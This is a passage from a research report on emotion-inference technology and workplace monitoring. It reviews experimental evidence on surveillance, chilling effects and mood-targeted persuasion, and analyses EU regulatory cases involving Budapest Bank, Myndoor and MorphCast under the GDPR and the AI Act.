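### Experiments on workplace monitoring

Most of the evidence on how monitoring affects people, as opposed to what they think of it, concerns electronic monitoring of calls, keystrokes, computer use and output. Applying this evidence to emotion scores is an extrapolation, because experiments that randomly assign real employees to emotion scoring are hard to find.

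*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 independent samples. Monitoring correlated at about 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. It was also associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules.

These effects are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. This is evidence against some critics' suggestion that monitoring is devastating for most people. The performance result weakens employers' case for monitoring at least as much, since it suggests that on average they gain nothing in return for the extra stress.

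*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of a study by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was transparent and less invasive, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no performance gain. The final analysis, published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022, covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. Transparency seems to improve workers' attitudes to monitoring without making it less stressful.

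Average results can hide cases in which monitoring improves performance. An earlier meta-analysis, Carroll (2006), found a positive correlation between monitoring and performance. *The Invisible Eye?*, which included call-centre workers, found that shorter gaps between electronic assessments were associated with better call quality. Frequent assessment may improve quality, or well-run teams may assess more often.

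*Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce and colleagues, provides stronger evidence for employers' case. It covers 392 US restaurants that introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because staff put more effort into sales. But missing money is objective, and a waiter can avoid an alert by not stealing, whereas an agent who is told to sound warmer may not know what to change.

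Other experiments found that watching people can backfire:

- In *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context* (1995), John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb monitored students doing data entry. Skilled students worked faster when monitored, and less skilled ones worked more slowly. Monitored students also reported more stress.
- Ethan Bernstein put curtains around some production lines in a Chinese phone factory for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). Output rose by 10–15%, partly because workers could try out better methods without managers watching.
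- Chase Thiel and colleagues told some participants that they were under surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), they report that the monitored participants cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct.

Monitoring by software may provoke more resistance than monitoring by people. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared the two in a series of experiments (*Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance*, 2024). Participants monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomy and complained more, and in one experiment they came up with fewer ideas. They minded less when the software was meant to help them develop rather than to judge them. This finding supports keeping coaching scores away from managers.

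Two smaller findings come closer to emotion inference because they involve cameras or recorded speech. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found lower job satisfaction and commitment among those whose employers monitored them closely through cameras, data entry, chats and phone recordings. Explaining the reasons for monitoring may not help much with recruitment. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a study in which people thought companies that monitored workers heavily were less ethical, even after hearing the usual justifications.

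Emotion inference could be more stressful than the monitoring in these studies, because people have less control over their feelings than over their typing. It could also be less stressful, if employees forget about a system that rarely sends them alerts. The interviews make the first possibility more plausible, but six exposed workers are too few to give a reliable effect size.

### Do people behave differently in public?

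Cameras can deter crime, which is usually the reason for installing them. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), by Eric Piza and colleagues, reviewed 40 years of research and found that areas with cameras had about 13% less crime than comparable areas. The reduction was largest in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violent crime.

The privacy objection is about lawful behaviour, such as joining a demonstration, sitting alone for an hour or crying on a bench. There is less evidence about how observation affects this behaviour. In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 report on live facial recognition, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used it. Some of them would probably have gone anyway, since it is easier to say this in a survey than to do it.

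Interviews give better evidence that some people change their behaviour. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists. Interviewees described avoiding meetings and limiting whom they contacted because they feared state surveillance. Many had reason to fear arrest or violence. A shopper in Lyon faces much smaller risks, so the effect won't be the same size there, even if the mechanism is the same.

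The clearest measurements of how observation affects people come from the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading such articles is legal. Other news could explain part of the fall, and people can avoid a web page more easily than a railway station.

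Being watched may also affect people in ways they don't notice. In *Big Brother* (2024), Kiley Seymour and colleagues had 54 volunteers look for faces in images that were hard to see. Those who knew cameras were filming them became aware of the faces almost a second sooner than the others. The researchers interpret this as a sign that being watched makes people more alert to others' gaze. The effect was measured in a laboratory task, and nobody has shown that it makes commuters feel worse.

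People can also get used to surveillance. For *Long-Term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues installed cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households. Over the first six months, most participants got used to them, but some also moved conversations elsewhere or avoided being naked in front of the cameras. The households had volunteered, unlike people on a station concourse.

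None of these studies tested whether people behave differently when they know software is analyzing their mood or gestures. Presumably some would try to look calm, as employees do, and people with tics, unusual gaits or expressive faces would find this hardest.

### Does knowing a person's mood make persuasion work?

Knowing how someone feels could help an advertiser choose what to say and when to say it. *On manipulation by emotional AI* examines what UK adults think about systems that profile emotions and use them to influence people, but their opinions can't show whether the influence works.

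Knowing a person's mood could, in principle, help an advertiser persuade them. In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion* (2004), David DeSteno and colleagues made participants feel sad or angry and then gave them arguments for a tax increase. Arguments about sad consequences worked better on sad participants, and arguments about infuriating consequences worked better on angry ones. The researchers knew each participant's mood because they had induced it, whereas an advertiser would have to infer it from a face or voice, and that inference can be wrong.

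Field studies mostly use a proxy for emotion, such as the weather, rather than measuring it. In *Sunny, Rainy, and Cloudy with a Chance of Mobile Promotion Effectiveness* (2017), Chenxi Li and colleagues analysed mobile phone promotions sent to millions of people. The purchase rate was about 1.2 times as high in sunny weather as in cloudy weather. This may be because people were in better moods or because they go out more when it is sunny.

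The best-known targeting experiments used personality, which is much more stable than mood. Sandra Matz and colleagues inferred Facebook users' personality traits from pages they liked, and showed advertisements to more than 3.5 million people. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) reports up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases when an advertisement matched a person's traits. Dean Eckles and colleagues replied that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may not have been comparable. Very few people in either group bought anything, so even a 50% increase meant few additional purchases relative to the number of people shown the advertisements.

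People's feelings can be changed through a screen, but the effect was tiny in the largest experiment. For *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014), Adam Kramer and colleagues altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers didn't try to sell users anything or change their opinions.

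Results are mixed on whether AI chatbots are more persuasive when they know something about the person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that the model was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had basic facts such as a participant's age and politics, but not clearly so without them. In a much larger study of nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than one percentage point. Neither study let the model see participants or hear their tone of voice. A model that could detect impatience and change its approach might be more persuasive, and current models make this easy to test.

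Until somebody publishes such results, arithmetic can give a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose half of an advertiser's audience is tense and half is relaxed, and that an advertisement sells to 12 in 1,000 viewers when it matches their mood and to 10 when it doesn't. Choosing advertisements at random would then sell to 11. A perfect mood detector would raise that to 12, but one that was right 60% of the time would raise it only to 11.2 (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10).

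That is an improvement of less than 2%, which is too small for any one viewer to notice. With a million viewers it would still bring in 200 extra sales, so a company might find it worthwhile.

An average gain also doesn't show who responded, and none of these experiments followed up with those people to find out whether they regretted it.

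## Whether the limits work in practice

Data protection authorities have already decided cases on how far existing law restricts emotion inference. In Hungary, a bank scored its callers' voices without telling them. In Italy, a company designed a stress detector so that employers couldn't see anyone's score, but the authority objected to one of the detector's features.

### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded every call to its customer service line. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated callers' emotional states. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days, according to the Hungarian authority's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*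 (2022). The software also measured the speed, volume and tone of speech, and the investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

A bank called unhappy customers to put things right, but they didn't know it had picked them partly by the sound of their voices. The privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention. The bank said that explaining the voice analysis would have made the introduction to each call too long. Customers also had no technical means of objecting, and the bank knew this when it planned the system.

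The software also analysed employees. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of their work.

The bank relied on legitimate interest instead of consent, citing its interest in keeping customers and in running its operations more efficiently. The Hungarian authority, known as the NAIH, found several faults with this argument:

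- The bank had not separated the processing it did to keep customers from the processing it did for efficiency, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). That made it hard to weigh either interest against people's rights.
- The bank's impact assessment acknowledged a high risk but didn't examine whether the analysis was proportionate. The safeguards it listed, such as the right to object, existed only on paper.
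- The software was poor at recognising emotions, so it was an unsuitable way to achieve the bank's aims.
- Employees needed a separate assessment because they were in a subordinate position, and the bank had no system of protections for them.

The point about accuracy gives legal force to the scientific doubts about emotion inference, since a company can hardly justify an intrusion that doesn't achieve its purpose. More accurate software would weaken this objection, but the other faults would remain. The NAIH didn't find the use of AI unlawful in itself. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) interprets the decision as allowing emotion analysis only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients.

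The bank also argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data. The NAIH disagreed, because each call had a unique number that linked it to the customer.

On 8 February 2022, the authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000). It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision.

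As of May 2026, this was still the largest GDPR fine in Hungary, about two and a half times the total fines the NAIH imposed in 2025. Spread over the period under investigation, though, it comes to only about €16,000 a month.

### Why the biometric rules played no part

FPF notes that the authority did not explicitly classify the voice data analysed for anger as biometric and treated it as ordinary personal data. The GDPR protects such data less strictly than special-category data.

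The likely reason is the purpose of the analysis. *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (2022) explains that the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation processes it to identify somebody uniquely. Budapest Bank could already identify its callers from the call records, so it had no need to identify them by voice. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about software that prompts call-centre agents to show more empathy when a customer seems angry.

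*EU law and emotion data* treats heart signals used for emotion inference as health data, which is special-category data. An employer that inferred stress from a person's pulse would therefore face stricter rules than one that inferred it from their voice, even if both systems produced the same label.

Sources disagree about whether the authority also applied the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, meaning those a machine makes alone. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority found automated decision-making. But *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a 2022 study of more than 70 decisions and guidance documents, quotes the authority as finding that "no direct decision-making is made". The study's account is more convincing because it quotes the decision and because employees chose whom to call.

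The case is therefore good evidence that ordinary data protection law can stop emotion inference without special rules on biometrics or automated decisions. Today the AI Act would also prohibit the bank from inferring its employees' emotions to rate their work, but not from ranking the customers.

### Myndoor

Myndoor, a company based near Milan, sells a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. An employer buys it, and each worker decides whether to turn it on. If they do, the plug-in analyses the messages they send, estimates their stress level and offers suggestions.

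Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports that many public bodies were using the plug-in. Inspectors visited Myndoor in June 2025, and the company told them that the public body named in the reports had not bought the plug-in. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) therefore concerns what employers could do with the plug-in in general.

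The Garante approved of the basic arrangement. It compared the plug-in to health insurance or counselling that an employer pays for but an employee uses privately. The employer has no right to know which treatments an employee claimed for or whether they saw a counsellor. Myndoor's technical safeguards likewise prevented employers from seeing workers' messages or individual stress results, and Myndoor itself was legally responsible for the data.

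The difficulty was an optional weekly report on the average stress of the employees who used the plug-in. Myndoor had restricted it in several ways:

- The system generated a report only if at least ten people were using the plug-in that week.
- On Teams, the report covered all of a client's users and could not single out a department.
- The client could view the report on Myndoor's platform but couldn't download the underlying data.
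- If the number of users fell below ten, the client lost access to old reports as well as new ones.

Only one client had ever received such a report. The automatic cut-off had worked in that case, as the client lost access when its number of users fell.

The Garante found no violation because data protection law applies only when someone processes personal data, and there was no evidence that any employer had done so. The one client that received a report lacked the extra information needed to tell whose stress the report described. The Garante did not assess whether the software could measure stress.

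### What the warning requires

The Garante nevertheless issued a formal warning, which the GDPR allows when planned processing is likely to break the law. It couldn't rule out that a future client might identify individual users from a report, and thought the risk would depend on the size of the employer and the make-up of its workforce. Ten users in a report would be much easier to identify in a company of 12 people, where they are nearly the whole workforce, than in a company of 5,000.

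The Garante also relied on a 1970 Italian law that forbids employers to collect information irrelevant to a worker's job, which it decided includes stress and other emotional states. An employer could not justify the analysis as preventive medicine either, because Italian law reserves preventive medicine at work for the company doctor.

Myndoor must now prevent employers from learning the information its system processes, "even indirectly", including through the report. The warning doesn't forbid the plug-in or a worker's private use of it. Myndoor might still be able to offer reports on very large groups, since the concern about identification may not apply to them, but the instruction is so broad that the safest course would be to stop offering reports altogether.

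The warning included no fine or deadline. If Myndoor continued to offer the reports, it could face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

The case supports much of the argument for built-in protections, since the design kept individual scores from employers. It also shows the limits of those protections, because the Garante did not consider a minimum group size sufficient.

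### Text and "engagement"

Myndoor's software analyses typed messages, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude written text from the ban on inferring emotions at work. In the podcast episode *AI Act loophole*, Bateman asks how the company got through the investigation despite the ban. The Garante cited the ban as confirming that employers must not receive such inferences about their staff. But it didn't discuss whether typed messages are biometric data, and its formal warning relied only on the GDPR and the Italian privacy code.

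The AI Act therefore probably has a gap for text, which Italian employment law fills. The 1970 law forbids employers from collecting irrelevant information about a worker, whether it comes from a camera, a chat message or an informal question. Workers in countries without such a law would have to rely more on the GDPR.

The gap could also matter for speech, because a call centre could transcribe its calls and infer agents' emotions from the words alone. In the study by El-Tawil and colleagues, models that analysed transcripts came closest to what speakers said they felt, so an employer might lose little by ignoring tone of voice. It is debatable whether the Commission's exclusion for written text covers a transcript of a recorded voice, but a supplier would have good reason to argue that it does.

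Renaming the output is a weaker way around the ban. MorphCast, whose software analyses faces on video calls, advertises "attention, engagement, and emotion analytics" for Zoom. Attention might mean only that somebody is looking at the screen, which is a visible behaviour. Engagement is harder to separate from emotion, because low engagement is close to boredom. The Commission does not let suppliers relabel an emotion as an "attitude", and the same reasoning would presumably apply here. A regulator would need to ask what the software measures and how customers use the score.

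### Customer analysis that captures staff

The EU ban allows a call centre to analyse customers' emotions, but every customer call also contains an employee's voice, so one system can easily be used to analyse both. Budapest Bank used the same recordings to find angry customers and to assess its staff.

If a telephone system records the two speakers separately, the company can leave the agent's recording out of the analysis. A single microphone on a shop counter makes this much harder.

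A system that ignores the agent's voice can still produce information about the agent. If a manager sorts customers' anger scores by the agent who took the call, each agent gets a score based on customers' emotions. An agent who handles cancelled loans will probably look worse than one who opens savings accounts. The ban on inferring employees' emotions may not cover this score, because the software has not inferred any employee's emotion, but the AI Act's separate high-risk rules for systems that evaluate workers could apply once they take effect.

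### MorphCast leaves the EU and returns

MorphCast began as an Italian company and opposed the EU restrictions early. In Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023), its founder, Stefano Bargagni, said the company faced "the threat of extinction". Major clients had halted projects because they feared for their reputations, and MorphCast was struggling to raise money. The AI Act was still a draft at the time.

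MorphCast later moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area in response to the ban, according to The Decoder. MorphCast (2025) stated in its September privacy policy that it did not offer its services in the EU.

A company can't avoid the AI Act just by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and to the EU employers that use them. It can avoid the Act by withdrawing from the EU market, but then it loses its customers there. For a time, the law therefore kept the product away from European workers, though American workers gained no protection from the move. The law also kept the product away from Europeans who might have wanted it for lawful purposes, such as interactive videos.

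At the end of May, MorphCast (2026) announced that its products were available in the EU again after the withdrawal. The company said that customers were responsible for using them lawfully and that it prohibited uses banned by the AI Act. It stressed that its core technology had been on the market before the Act came into force and had remained "substantially unchanged" since.

That last statement could help MorphCast claim the Act's exemption from high-risk duties for older systems. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices, so it doesn't protect an employer that uses the software to infer employees' emotions. But the exemption gives MorphCast a reason not to retrain its model, even if retraining would make it more accurate or less biased.

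### Restrictions that suppliers set themselves

In June 2022, Microsoft said it would retire the features of its face-analysis service that inferred emotions. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across groups and situations, and privacy concerns. New customers were barred from the features immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them.

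This was a real restriction because it removed the feature instead of asking customers to use it responsibly, but it covered only one type of signal. The Decoder lists Microsoft's Azure cloud among the services that still offer sentiment analysis of internal communications.

Suppliers of general-purpose models can also restrict emotion inference through their usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording was not limited to biometric data, so it appeared to cover text as well. But a supplier can change its policy at any time, and an employee usually can't enforce a contract between an employer and a software company.

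In March, MorphCast (2026) introduced terms of use that prohibit customers from inferring workers' emotions "for the purpose of making employment, disciplinary, performance-evaluation, or termination decisions", unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The prohibition applies worldwide, so on paper it gives workers in most of the United States more protection than their own laws do. But how much it protects them depends on its wording. The EU ban also applies to a manager who watches employees' emotions during a meeting without making any decision about them, while MorphCast's clause doesn't mention that case.

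The terms also require customers to tell people about the analysis before it starts and let them refuse or stop it at any time, whereas the transparency rule in the EU's AI Act requires only notice.

MorphCast would have difficulty checking whether customers obey the limits. Its software analyses faces on the user's device and doesn't send images or individual emotion scores to the company. This protects people's privacy from MorphCast, but also prevents the company from seeing that a customer is monitoring employees. MorphCast can automatically block its software in a particular country, but not for a particular purpose. It can demand information from customers and suspend those who don't provide it.

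The terms also forbid customers from publishing performance test results without MorphCast's written consent. That makes it harder for outsiders to learn how well the product works.

Some suppliers have been more cautious than their contracts or the law required. Beyond Emotion, a German start-up, told Science|Business in 2023 that it had turned down a call centre that wanted to monitor its employees' concentration, because it couldn't be sure the system would be used responsibly. iMotions, which sells research software, advises customers not to study students in lectures or exams until the scope of the EU ban is clearer. These decisions suggest a ban can affect behaviour before anybody pays a fine, though some of the caution may prevent harmless research.

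### The enforcement record

Neither Budapest Bank nor Myndoor received a penalty under the EU AI Act's ban on emotion inference at work. The bank's case predated the Act, and Myndoor received only a warning under data protection law.

Authorities could not impose fines under the ban until August 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *European Commission and AI guidelines on prohibited practices*. They can also order a company to correct a system, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawing a prohibited product could protect more people than a fine, because it affects every employer that uses the product.

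Enforcement varies by country. Ireland has given the job to its Workplace Relations Commission and France to the CNIL, according to *EU AI Act Shock*, an April 2026 trade article from UC Today. The article predicted the first major case that year. The *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's Bundesnetzagentur says that authorities must assess each case separately. A supplier that relies on the exclusion for text therefore can't be certain that a regulator or court will agree that it applies.

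Authorities have been more willing to act against other kinds of workplace monitoring. The NAIH fined an electronics manufacturer seven million forints (about €19,000) for filming employees during breaks in cafeterias and rest areas. In France, the CNIL fined Amazon €32 million over its monitoring of warehouse workers, and the Conseil d'État reduced this to €15 million in December 2025, according to PPC Land. An employer that collects emotion scores therefore already faces a real risk of a fine under the GDPR, even without one under the AI Act.

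### How anybody would find out

A company that breaks the ban is unlikely to disclose it. Workers may see a prompt on a screen or hear a score mentioned in a meeting, and a union can ask questions on their behalf, but passers-by have no such clues.

The known cases often came to light by chance. The Hungarian authority learned of Budapest Bank's analysis during another procedure. Press reports led the Garante to Myndoor, a photograph on Reddit of a software error on a public screen exposed the Canadian shopping-centre maps, and a freedom-of-information request uncovered the British station trials. Freedom-of-information requests generally don't work against private companies, and software errors won't always be visible to the public.

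In the EU, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. This helps somebody who already suspects a particular company, but only while the company still has the data. Budapest Bank stored its emotion results for 45 days, so a customer who called on 1 March and asked for the data on 20 April would have been too late.

Privacy protections can make it harder for people to get their own scores. Myndoor says it now knows its users only by a code that doesn't reveal who they are. If a company really can't connect a score to a person, it may be unable to give that person the score.

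Inspectors can look for evidence that contains no images or emotion scores, such as invoices. MorphCast charges for video calls by the minute for each person its software tracks. An hour-long meeting of ten people uses about 60 billable minutes if the software analyses only the host, and about 600 if it analyses everyone. An employer that said it tracked only the host would have trouble explaining the larger number.

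Inspectors have limited time. The NAIH, Hungary's data protection authority, had 4,855 investigations in progress in 2025 and has 139 employees. That is about 35 investigations per employee, counting staff who don't investigate. Most of its decisions are not public, so workers and customers can't easily learn from earlier cases what to look for.

The Hungarian authority has also reviewed AI use across a group of banks, including how they check their models' accuracy and control tools that staff use without approval. A similar review of call centres would be a sensible way to look for emotion inference, because call centres already hold many recordings and can add the analysis without installing anything that callers or agents would notice. Such a review wouldn't depend on a customer guessing that software had scored a call.

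Employees who operate the systems can also provide information. At Budapest Bank, the employees who chose which customers to call back worked directly from the software's list. EU law prohibits retaliation against employees who report breaches of data protection rules, but they first have to realise that the list may be illegal.
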